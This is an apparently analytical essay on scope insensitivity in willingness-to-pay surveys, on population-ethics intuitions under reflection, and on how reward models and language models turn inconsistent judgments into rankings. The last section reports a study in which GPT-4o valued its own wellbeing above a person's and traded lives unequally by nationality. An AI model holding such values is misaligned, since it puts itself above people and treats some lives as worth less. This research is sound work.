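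Desvousges and colleagues conclude that people struggle to put a meaningful value on such small changes in a population. But the questionnaire may have made the numbers easier to ignore. Besides giving the number of deaths, it described them as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route, and the first two descriptions sound alike.

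The economist Richard Carson is the main critic of these studies. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he objects that a quick questionnaire in a shopping mall does not encourage people to pay attention. He reanalysed the bird answers without the highest and lowest offers and found that offers rose slightly with the percentage of birds saved, from about $48 when the nets saved almost none of the population to about $64 when they saved 2 percent. Carson accepts that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity.

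Schkade and Payne repeated the survey with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, and they reported no significant difference. A few very large offers distorted these averages, which were $54, $62 and $88 without the two largest. Carson also found a significant upward trend in the full data after accounting for the order of the sizes. The repeated survey therefore supports the claim that offers rise far more slowly than the number of birds, but not the claim that they don't rise at all.

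### Wilderness areas and rescue equipment

Diamond, Hausman and Leonard (1993), in *Does Contingent Valuation Measure Preferences?*, reported a similar result, also with Exxon's support. They asked separate groups how much they would pay to prevent logging in one of three wilderness areas in the western United States, which covered 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They found no significant difference between the amounts the groups would pay.

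Their statistical test ignored the order of the sizes. When Carson and a colleague fitted a straight line to the same answers, offers rose with acreage, and a trend that strong would appear by chance alone in only about one in a hundred surveys. The same study also compared a much wider range of sizes. People offered an average of $28.54 to protect one area with about a tenth of the total acreage, and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas.

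In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people who say what they would pay for a public good are buying moral satisfaction. In their telephone survey, one group offered an average of $136 for a broad package of environmental services. A second group offered $152 for better disaster preparation, intended as one part of that package. A third group, asked only about rescue equipment and trained staff, intended as one part of disaster preparation, offered $123. Yet when the first group divided up its $136, it gave only $14 to rescue equipment, about a ninth of what the third group offered.

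Carson replies that people who have already paid for other things have less money left and may need the next item less, so ordinary economics predicts that an item will be worth less when it comes late in a list. He adds that people who hear "environmental services" have little reason to think of disaster preparedness, so the first group may not have realised that their package included it. He also disputes Kahneman's earlier finding that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Kahneman published a graph of the results but no statistical test, and Carson reads a difference of about 50 percent from it.

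### Surveys in which size does matter

Carson lists more than 30 studies that asked separate groups what they would pay for different amounts of something and found that people offered significantly more for the larger amount. At least 19 of them concerned things that many respondents would never use, such as distant forests. One asked about preventing different numbers of deaths in car accidents. Two of the clearest results came from long in-person interviews that used pictures and maps to explain what was at stake. Carson blames most failures to find a difference on small samples, vague descriptions and hurried interviews.

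The exact count is open to dispute. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) counts 22 relevant studies in the same review, of which four found no effect of size and two had mixed results. On either count, most studies found some effect, so insensitivity is not inevitable. But the scope test, as Carson himself says, concerns only the direction of the difference. A study passes if people reliably offer more for the larger amount, even if they offer only slightly more for something a hundred times as large.

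A Norwegian survey shows how much the size of the effect can depend on the analysis. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) analysed answers from 1,400 people, who each read about one of four possible oil spills near the Lofoten islands and said whether they would accept a certain yearly tax to prevent it. The paper estimated that households would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill, 1,418 for a medium one, 1,639 for a large one and 1,869 for a very large one. Only the difference between the smallest and largest amounts was clear. That difference shrank when the paper used a method that assumed less about how people's values were distributed, which gave 1,141 kroner for the small spill and 1,327 for the very large one.

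Lopes and Kipperberg also calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in payment for each 1 percent change in the size of the damage. At an elasticity of 1, payments grow in proportion to the damage, and at 0 they don't grow at all. The elasticity was 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills and averaged 0.18 over all six pairs of spills. Judging by their formula and the 0.27 figure, the largest spill soiled over 50 times as much coastline as the smallest.

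We can put both sides' results on the same scale by comparing how much the stakes grew with how much the offers grew.

| Comparison | Growth in size | Growth in average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 times | 1.1 times |
| Birds, thinking aloud, two largest offers removed | 100 times | 1.6 times |
| One wilderness area and all 57 | about 10 times | 2.8 times |
| Smallest and largest Norwegian spills | over 50 times | 1.7 times |

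Both sides are partly right. As Carson says, people usually offer to pay more for a larger benefit, but their offers rise far less than proportionally, even in studies that support his view.

The latest review adds little on this question, because few of its tests compare different amounts. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 120 sets of yes-or-no answers like the Norwegian ones. They found 52 pairs of groups for which theory predicts which group should pay more, but only nine pairs differed in the amount offered. With one standard way of estimating average payments, four of the nine showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Across all 52 pairs, the share that did so ranged from 35 to 73 percent, depending on the method of estimation. Whitehead and colleagues warn against judging contingent valuation by these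 figures. A yes or no shows only whether the most someone would pay is above or below one price, so a small survey can easily miss a real difference.

### Feelings about many victims

The psychologist Paul Slovic calls it "psychic numbing" when people's feelings fail to keep up with a growing number of victims. Caviola and Greene summarise research of this kind in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, writing that saving 1,000 lives feels about the same as saving 10, and that a single identified victim can sometimes move people more than 100 "statistical" ones.

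Someone can feel the same about two rescues and still choose the larger one, so these findings are weaker evidence about people's values than about their emotions. Comparing one identified victim with 100 statistical ones also varies both the number of victims and how much people know about them. To isolate the effect of number, researchers have to compare one identified victim with several identified victims.

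If people do care less about saving two lives than about saving one, that will be hard to defend as a preference. Even if the second life adds less value than the first, saving both is still better than saving one. Only someone who thought the second life was bad would have a reason to care less about saving both.

### Paying for one batch after another

A simple argument seems to show that the shoppers' answers are mistaken. Suppose someone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds. Afterwards they have $80 less and the population is larger by 2,000 out of 8.5 million. These changes are so small that they should be willing to pay another $80 for another 2,000 birds. Ten such payments would save 20,000 birds for $800. It would be odd to accept each payment but refuse to pay $800 for all 20,000 birds together, and even odder to offer only $78.

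The argument is weaker for 200,000 birds, because 100 payments come to $8,000. Many households could not afford that, and each payment would make the next one harder to afford. Comparing 2,000 birds with 20,000 mostly avoids this problem.

The argument assumes that each batch of birds is worth as much as the one before. This remains almost true even if birds become less valuable as they become more common, because there were already so many of them. Suppose that each doubling of the population adds the same amount of value, so that each additional bird is worth less than the last. Saving 20,000 birds would still be worth 9.99 times as much as saving 2,000, or about $799.

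A better objection to the argument is that people are not paying for a number of birds. Carson notes that the economist Peter Diamond's version of the argument treats preventing oil from killing some birds as equivalent to adding the same number of birds to the population. But some people may care specifically about stopping the ponds from killing birds. In every version of the survey, the nets would prevent the deaths that the questionnaire described, so a shopper who wanted to solve that problem could offer the same amount whichever version they saw. The survey never asked anyone what they would pay to save a second 2,000 birds while others went on dying.

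This makes the shopper consistent only if they care about solving the problem and not about how many birds that saves. They would have to be indifferent between nets that save 2,000 birds and nets that save 200,000 at the same price. Probably few people would say they were indifferent if they saw both offers together. Such indifference is even harder to accept when human lives are at stake, because the people in the tenth batch have as much to lose as those in the first.

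### Four explanations, and doubt about the offer

People may fail to register the difference between the numbers. If so, they should respond more to size when they see several sizes together, and Carson reports that they almost always do. Critics answer that people who see several sizes raise their offers only to look consistent. But that does not explain a survey in which people valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third hardly at all. The third would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers and driven out some species, so people were considering what each rise would do.

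Kahneman and Knetsch argue that people pay to feel they have done their part, and that a small cause can provide that feeling as well as a large one. If this were the whole explanation, people would offer similar amounts for almost any good cause, but their offers vary greatly. Carson mentions a survey in which Florida anglers offered an average of 65 cents for a plan to increase their catch of one fish, and another in which people offered almost $700 for large improvements in several national environmental programmes. Moral satisfaction may still play a part. When Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for people who gave charitable habits or support for all environmental causes as a reason, the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills rose from 0.27 to 0.38.

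Limited budgets can also keep offers low. Most of a household's income goes on fixed costs, so it may have little to spare for birds or beaches, however much its members care. But in the Norwegian data, taking account of income did not make people look more sensitive to size. The elasticity fell slightly, to 0.23. Desvousges and colleagues think people tend to ignore their budgets when they answer hypothetical questions. If so, budgets cannot explain much of the pattern.

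Sometimes the value of an extra unit really does fall quickly. In a study of giant pandas that Lopes and Kipperberg describe, people offered 72 cents per hectare for the first five hectares, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. A larger number can even be worse. Heberlein and colleagues asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about having 300 or 800 wolves in the region. Someone might want enough wolves for the species to survive there, but not so many that they threaten livestock.

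People who doubt that a plan will work can give the same flat answers even when none of these explanations applies. If someone thinks a modest plan has a 90 percent chance of working and a plan ten times as ambitious has only a 9 percent chance, they could reasonably offer the same amount for both. In one survey that Carson discusses, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three quarters of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could save them all. In the Norwegian survey, accounting for each spill's perceived likelihood raised the elasticity to 0.41, the largest increase from any factor tested.

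### Telling an error from a preference

How an AI should treat these answers depends on which explanation is right. If people failed to notice the number, their answers are mistaken by the people's own standards, and an AI should give them less weight. If people doubted the plan or were short of money, their answers are sensible, but an AI would be wrong to take them as a measure of a bird's value. The desire for moral satisfaction is a real preference too, although it concerns the giver more than the birds. Only diminishing value, or the wish to solve a problem whatever its size, would give an AI a reason to treat the larger number as hardly more important.

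A good test would show the same people both numbers of birds, make sure they understood and believed the description, and have them decide how to spend somebody else's money. If they then preferred to save 200,000 birds and wanted to change their earlier answer, their insensitivity was a mistake. If they still gave little weight to the extra birds and could accept the consequences, such as refusing a slightly more expensive plan that saves a hundred times as many, it was a preference. A reason that depends on the number, like the one about wolves, would strengthen the case that it was a preference.

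By this standard, much of the insensitivity in the bird survey looks like error. Each shopper saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, and people usually respond to size when they see more than one number. But the correct response need not be proportional to size, and none of these surveys shows how much it should increase as the numbers grow.

### From thousands to trillions

The results do not fully support either side of the dispute about large numbers. Broome distrusts intuitions about tens of billions of people, but the shoppers' answers hardly changed with the number of birds, even at 20,000. Pummer thinks a football fan can picture that many people in a stadium. If people ignore numbers they can picture, limited imagination cannot fully explain why. In that case, their judgments may go wrong long before the numbers reach billions.

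That is a problem for Pummer too, because his readers' steady confidence about 4 and 128 years of hangnail pain could come from the same failure to register numbers. However, his readers see all the durations together, unlike the shoppers in the bird survey, so the survey is only weak evidence against him.

The surveys provide even less evidence about trillions. Small differences between curves that fit the Norwegian answers become large far beyond the range of the data. If the elasticity were 0.27 at every scale, a harm ten times as large would count 1.9 times as much, and a harm a trillion times as large about 1,700 times as much. If it were 0.18, the figures would be 1.5 and about 145. The two rules differ by less than a quarter for the smaller harm and by a factor of 12 for the larger one. A third rule could follow either curve as far as the largest spill and then stay flat, and we could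 not use the survey to tell it apart from the others.

Asking about larger numbers would not solve this, because people can't offer more money than they have. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and offers $25 for 2,000 birds would reach their whole income at 4 million birds if their offers rose in proportion. Beyond that point, a person who cared equally about every bird would have to give the same answer as one who ignored any additional birds.

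## Whether reflection makes judgments about populations and extinction more consistent

Coherent extrapolated volition and similar procedures rely on the hope that people who thought longer and knew more would stop contradicting themselves, and perhaps come to agree. But people could each become consistent and still disagree about whether Huemer's small, happy world A is better than his crowded world Z. A few experiments have asked ordinary people about vast populations and human extinction, and some tested whether people answer differently after being prompted to think.

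### What people say about whole populations

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues report nine online studies of about 4,200 Americans. In the first three, participants judged what share of a world's people must be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. In one, 474 people imagined a world where everyone felt as if they were either falling in love or being tortured. Their average answer was about 75 percent, whether the question was about the share of happy people or the share of happy time in each life. Another 356 people used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. Their answers ranged from 62 percent, when extreme happiness had to outweigh mild suffering, to 82 percent, when mild happiness had to outweigh extreme suffering. In the third study, 278 people accepted that the happiness and suffering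 were mild and equally intense. They still required about 61 percent on average, although the most common answer was 51 percent.

In two more studies, people judged how adding one person would change a world. The 157 people in the first study thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding a miserable one worsened it, whereas some philosophers think that creating a happy person is neutral and creating a miserable one is bad. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, the average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 to a world of a million neutral people, and 3.08 for adding someone at −100. The second study, of 369 people, found the same symmetry for an empty world and for a world of 10 billion. So people seemed to give suffering extra weight when they judged a whole world, but not when they judged the addition of one person.

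In the next study, 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, averaging 5.12 on a scale where 7 was a strong preference for the larger civilisation. But they slightly preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion, averaging 3.71. A model trained only on the answers about thousands would therefore mispredict the answers about billions. Worries about overcrowding may explain part of the reversal, since several people mentioned it in their comments even though the instructions ruled it out.

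Another 825 participants compared a population of 4,000 at welfare level +60 with one of 6,000 at +40, and similar pairs with millions or billions of people. They clearly preferred the happier, smaller population, although total welfare was the same. Only 47 percent recognised that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly had the same preference. Participants therefore cared about both average and total welfare. The last two studies tested cases where the two conflicted.

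### Thinking fast and thinking hard

In the first of these, 461 participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 with a larger population at a lower level, or 1,000 people at −100 with a larger population that was less unhappy. Caviola and colleagues told half the participants to answer quickly from the gut and the other half to think "long and hard". In the table, scores above 4 favour the population with the better total happiness, and scores below 4 favour the one with the better average.

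| Larger population | Happy, gut | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

The reflective group's average was closer to the total view in every row, by about half a point for happy populations and a third of a point for unhappy ones. The instruction accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. Even the reflective group leaned towards 1,000 people at +100 over a billion at +50, although the larger population's total welfare is 500,000 times as great.

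The last study, of 482 people, came close to testing benign addition. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same people plus another 1,000 at +10, +50 or +90. Unlike in Huemer's step from A to A+, the original people gained nothing. The gut group leaned against adding the extra people, averaging 3.33, while the reflective group was almost neutral at 3.91.

Other participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same people plus another 1,000 who suffered less. This comparison is like Parfit's example of the two hells, which Beckstead uses against averaging. Participants tended to prefer the larger population. The gut group averaged 2.73 and the reflective group 3.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups leaned the same way even when the extra people were at −90. Telling people to reflect therefore had no clear effect on the judgment that most philosophers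 would consider the most obvious mistake.

When Caviola and colleagues then asked the question in general terms, people agreed with Beckstead that it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if those people suffered less than the current average. Of those who judged unhappy populations, 35 percent followed the total view on the general question but averaging on the cases, so their principle conflicted with their own case judgments. For happy populations, the figure was 27 percent. The paper gives these shares for both instructions combined, so they don't show whether reflection made such conflicts rarer.

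There is also no sign that reflection brought people's answers closer together. In eight of the ten comparisons in the table, the reflective group's answers were more spread out than the gut group's. Some of this extra spread is expected when an average moves away from the end of a scale.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge by the average because they can read it directly from the description, but have to multiply to find the total. If a survey stated the totals and left people to work out the averages, gut answers might favour the total. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that reflection always supports the total view.

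### Whether the options change the answer

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. One of the experts, Stijn Bruers, has only "weak confidence" in the finding that people value adding a happy person as much as they object to adding a miserable one, according to a summary by David Reinstein. Bruers expects the result to depend on which populations people can choose from.

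Huemer's worlds show how this could happen. Someone choosing between A and A+ might accept benign addition and pick A+. If Z were also available, the same person might pick A, because they would find it hard to accept A+ and still refuse Z. Both choices are understandable, but no single ranking of the worlds produces both. A developer who collected only pairwise comparisons would learn that the person prefers A+ to A and wrongly predict that they would never choose A when A+ was available.

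Bruers proposes a survey to test whether people who prefer one population to another still do so when a third becomes available, and after they learn that their choices could lead to the repugnant or sadistic conclusion.

Bruers also suggests why the studies of whole worlds seem to conflict with the studies of one added person. Caviola and colleagues asked how many people must be happy for a world to be "overall positive". If they had asked how many must be unhappy for it to be overall negative, participants might have required a large majority there too. Participants would then be cautious about calling a world good or bad, without giving suffering extra weight.

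The other evaluator, who is anonymous, doubts that the answers measure moral views at all, since nobody has experience of choosing between populations. The evaluator also objects to statements about what "people believe", because an average of very different views may not be anyone's view. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, finds it very hard to get people to consider only the new person's life and not the effects on parents and society.

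### Giving up the principle or the case

Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, studied more directly how people resolve conflicts between principles and case judgments. They asked 543 people online which principles of population ethics they endorsed and how they judged specific cases. Participants whose answers conflicted could withdraw the principle, change the case judgment, or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to withdraw the principle.

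The order of the questions also affected support for two versions of utilitarianism, which fewer people endorsed if they had judged the cases first. Schoenegger and Grodeck found no significant effect of order for the other principles, including one that counts only effects on particular people.

So most participants revised their views in a way closer to Pummer's approach than to Huemer's. But the experiment tested only a narrow form of reflective equilibrium, in which people consider just their principles and their judgments about cases. Huemer would want people to hear why some judgments are unreliable. Participants may also have found it easy to withdraw a principle they had endorsed only minutes earlier.

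The two experiments suggest that different kinds of brief reflection can change people's judgments in different ways. Telling people to think hard moved their answers towards the total view, while showing them that a principle conflicted with a case made them more likely to abandon the principle. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments on other dilemmas in which people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. This suggests that thinking harder does not simply make people count consequences more.

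There is better evidence that judging cases a second time reduces simple inconsistencies. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that were meant to be morally equivalent, and gave different answers to the two cases in 62 percent of the pairs. When they judged the cases again, inconsistency fell by an average of 23 percent among people who saw the cases separately and 38 percent among those who saw each pair together. It fell by 48 percent among those who also reviewed their first answers for consistency, but the further improvement was not statistically significant. About 30 percent of the inconsistent pairs did not change at all.

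The obvious way to resolve those inconsistencies is to give both cases the same answer. But people may not notice a cycle in their judgments about A, A+ and Z, and those who do still have to decide which judgment to give up. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people were better at spotting inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating people together instead of one at a time.

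### How bad extinction would be

Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought it was the difference between the two wars, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, because it involves far more deaths.

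Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the smaller death toll from 99 percent to 80 percent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. If 8 billion people were alive, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction another 1.6 billion. But Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives. If those lives count equally, extinction would be over a million times as bad as the smaller catastrophe.

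Schubert and colleagues surveyed 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. If participants ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected, the survey then asked them which difference was greater. The table gives the percentage of these participants who chose the difference between near-extinction and extinction, meaning that they found extinction "uniquely bad".

| What people read | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
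|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44 | 35 | not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | not tested |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | not tested |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long, wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

As Parfit predicted, most people do not at first judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and overlook the future, which would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. British responses to a version in which people are sterilized rather than killed also support this explanation, but the effect in the United States was not statistically significant.

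Not all of these changes show people correcting themselves. Someone can consistently think that extinction is uniquely bad if it prevents a wonderful future, but not if it prevents a future like the present. The last row shows that people's judgments depend on how good the future would be, as Parfit's reasoning would predict.

The reminder comes closer to prompting reflection, because it describes the same three outcomes. Participants read that survivors could recover and have a long future, whereas extinction would end humanity's future. People who had overlooked this may have changed their answers for a good reason. But the reminder includes only considerations that make extinction seem worse. Schubert and colleagues did not test a reminder to think about the pain and grief of 6 billion deaths, which might have moved people the other way.

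The reminder also reduced agreement. The British participants split almost evenly when given it, whereas 77 percent chose the same answer without it. Schubert and colleagues also questioned people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Without any reminder, 24 of these 28 people found extinction uniquely bad. They had probably thought about the question for much longer, but people who already cared about the distant future may also have been more likely to choose that cause.

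In both general samples, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought might lead more people to that conclusion. But this result compares different people, who may also differ in education or values, and doesn't show what any of them would conclude after thinking longer.

### What a short prompt can and cannot show

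These surveys show that many first answers are unstable. If reading one paragraph can double the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad, an AI that treated the original answers as settled values would be relying on what people happened to have in mind when asked.

The surveys provide much less evidence about where long reflection would lead. Caviola and colleagues had no group without instructions, so hurrying may have moved people towards the average while thinking had no effect. Telling people not to follow their gut "blindly" may also have suggested that the researchers expected a different answer. Each person answered under only one instruction, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing their mind. Participants had only minutes to think, far less than people would have in Yudkowsky's procedure.

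A better experiment would follow the same people for several months and vary the order of the arguments. At the start, everyone would compare A, A+ and Z in pairs and say which general principles they accept. One group would then hear the arguments for Z and, a few weeks later, the arguments for A. A second group would hear them in the opposite order. Supporters of each side would write the arguments for it. A third group would spend the same time on an unrelated subject. Three months after the last session, everyone would answer the original questions again without any prompt.

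Suppose 30 percent of each group preferred Z to A at the start. The final answers could then distinguish three possibilities.

| Z's arguments first | A's arguments first | Unrelated subject | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30% | The order of the arguments determined the answer |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | Any effect of the arguments wore off |
| 45% | 45% | 30% | Reflection moved both groups to the same split |

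The researchers would also count how many people still had a cycle in their judgments. In the first row, reflection might have made people more consistent by removing most of the cycles, while leaving the two groups far apart. Even in the third row, where the two groups would give the same mix of answers, people within each group would still disagree. Showing some participants all three worlds together could test whether Bruers is right that the available options matter.

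In *Consequences and Convictions*, participants gave their views on seven bioethical controversies. A week later, they reflected on the consequences of one and answered all seven questions again. Changes on the other six show how much people's answers vary when they haven't reflected on the question. A study of judgments about populations could include unrelated moral questions to measure the same variation.

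The study should also measure people's views after each session. If the gap between the groups kept shrinking, longer reflection might close it. If the gap stopped shrinking while it was still wide, more time would probably not be enough to bring the groups together.

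## What language models learn from inconsistent human judgments

Developers cannot wait for people to finish reflecting on vast populations, so they train models on the judgments people give now, including contradictory ones. A model might copy the contradictions, reconcile them in a ranking that few people hold, or replace people's judgments with different ones.

### A ranking the judges do not share

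A standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each option a score, s, and predicts the share of people who will prefer option i to option j:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a wider gap predicts a larger majority. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's answers as well as possible.

Suppose a developer asks people to compare Huemer's three worlds: A, which is small and happy; A+, which adds many people with barely good lives; and Z, which is crowded. Ninety percent prefer A+ to A, 70 percent prefer Z to A+, and 80 percent prefer A to Z. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores for the worlds can match all three majority preferences.

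If the developer collects equally many answers about each pair, the best fit reproduces the average support that judges gave each world. A gets 10 percent support against A+ and 80 percent against Z, an average of 45 percent. Z also averages 45 percent, and A+ averages 60 percent. A and Z therefore get equal scores. A+ scores higher than both by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which predicts that 60 percent of people will prefer A+ to A and 60 percent will prefer it to Z.

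| Judgment | Judges who hold it | Best fit, equal numbers of answers | Best fit, ten times as many answers about A and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is better than A | 90% | 60% | 47% |
| Z is better than A+ | 70% | 40% | 27% |
| A is better than Z | 80% | 50% | 76% |

When each pair gets the same number of answers, the reward model ranks A+ first, although 70 percent of the judges prefer Z to it. It also ties A with Z, although 80 percent prefer A. A model trained to earn high scores would learn to choose A+ whenever all three worlds were available. More answers in the same proportions would not change the ranking, but it depends partly on which questions the developer asks most. If the developer asked about A and Z ten times as often as about the other pairs, A would come first, and the reward model would contradict the majority on two of the three pairs.

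The percentages also contain information that the scores lose. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three judgments, so 100 such people could agree at most 200 times. The actual total is 240 per 100 people, so if the same people answered all three questions, at least 40 percent of them contradicted themselves.

The example assumes that the three worlds are answers to the same question, such as which rules to adopt for settling other planets. A reward model usually scores an answer together with its question. If each pair of worlds came with its own question, the reward model could score A low when the question compares it with A+ and high when the question compares it with Z. It could then match all three majorities, and training would reproduce the cycle instead of removing it.

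### Raters who disagree with themselves

The Bradley–Terry formula treats people's departures from its predictions as random noise, which should average out over many answers. Human feedback does contain a lot of noise. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from two datasets of people's ratings. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated this same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person, rating harmfulness, gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request.

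In one dataset, people gave scores at least 15 points apart to a fifth of the near-identical items they rated. In the other, where the matched items were less similar, they did so for over a third.

The less consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so the errors did not cancel out. Removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

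These people were rating chatbot conversations, and judgments about vast populations may be even less stable, since few people have an opinion about Z before someone asks. Better measurement could reduce this kind of inconsistency, but the cycle in the invented example would remain even if every judge gave the same three answers every time.

### Coherent choices, at least on average

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that large language models can have consistent preferences despite their messy training data. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Random choices would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets contained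 one. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. But the paper is mainly about a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

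A low rate of cycles among ordinary outcomes is weak evidence about the paradoxes. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1 percent would still mean about 200,000 cycles. Philosophers also chose A, A+ and Z because these worlds produce a cycle, and a random sample of outcomes is unlikely to include similar worlds.

The method may also create some of the consistency it measures. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what such averaging can hide. They gave five models pairs of short stories about violations of seven moral principles and asked which wrong was worse. Each model judged the pairs in both orders at six levels of severity, making 12 sets in all.

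In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking predicted the more likely choice in every pair, but the model also made every choice with at least 90 percent probability in only 8. Wasson and colleagues also checked whether a model might be switching between several consistent rankings, as a group of consistent people would. Only 13 sets passed this test. The judges in the invented example would also fail it. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or changed whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

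Averaging each model's 12 sets removed most of this disorder. Four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 individual sets, much as the reward model produced a ranking that the judges did not share.

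Averaging over both orders of the options is sometimes well justified. A model that is indifferent between two options but has to choose may always pick the first, and the average then correctly shows a tie. Wasson and colleagues also measured the models' answers without any reasoning, and models that reason first may be more consistent.

Consistent choices do not guarantee consistent amounts, either. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $50 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to exchange the first for the second. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' numerical estimates for this kind of consistency and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. This matters for extreme cases because a ranking of outcomes is not enough to evaluate a gamble.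 Deciding whether to take one of the devil's swaps requires knowing how much better ten years are than one.

### What a life is worth to a model

Mazeika and colleagues also used models' choices to calculate exchange rates between lives. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

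The format of the questions may explain much of this. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries. The model valued all the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral middle, but its answers formed a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale without one. Forced choices can therefore make a model look biased when it would treat people equally if given a neutral option. They also hide the difference between a slight preference and a tie.

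The shape of the value curves matters more for large numbers than the gaps between countries do. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the value of N units of a good, such as lives saved, as

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

and this often fitted the models' choices very well. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from a million to 10 million. That is a strong form of scope insensitivity, although the value never stops rising.

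If this curve held at every scale, each swap in the devil's bargain would add only a fixed amount to the value of the years on offer. An agent that maximised expected value on this curve would accept roughly 1,000 of the 50,000 swaps and stop with about a 37 percent chance of living. The agent would still be reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because the curve has no upper limit. No one has shown that a model's choices follow the curve that far.

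### Cautious bids without human reasons

People bid little for the St Petersburg game, despite its infinite expected value. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offered the game to 28 models and asked for the most each would pay. The median bid was $10 at one randomness setting, where 26 models gave a finite amount, and $20 at the other, where 25 did. Huang and colleagues consider these bids similar to people's, though the students in Hayden and Platt's study bid the equivalent of only about $3.50 for prizes of this size.

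Altered versions of the game suggested that most models were not bidding for the reasons people do. One version stopped after 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21. Of the 28 models, 26 based their bids on that figure with more randomness, and 25 did without it. Using that figure raised the typical bid, even though a limit on the tosses can only make the game worse. People seem to react differently, since the typical offer in Hayden and Platt's study hardly changed when the tosses were limited.

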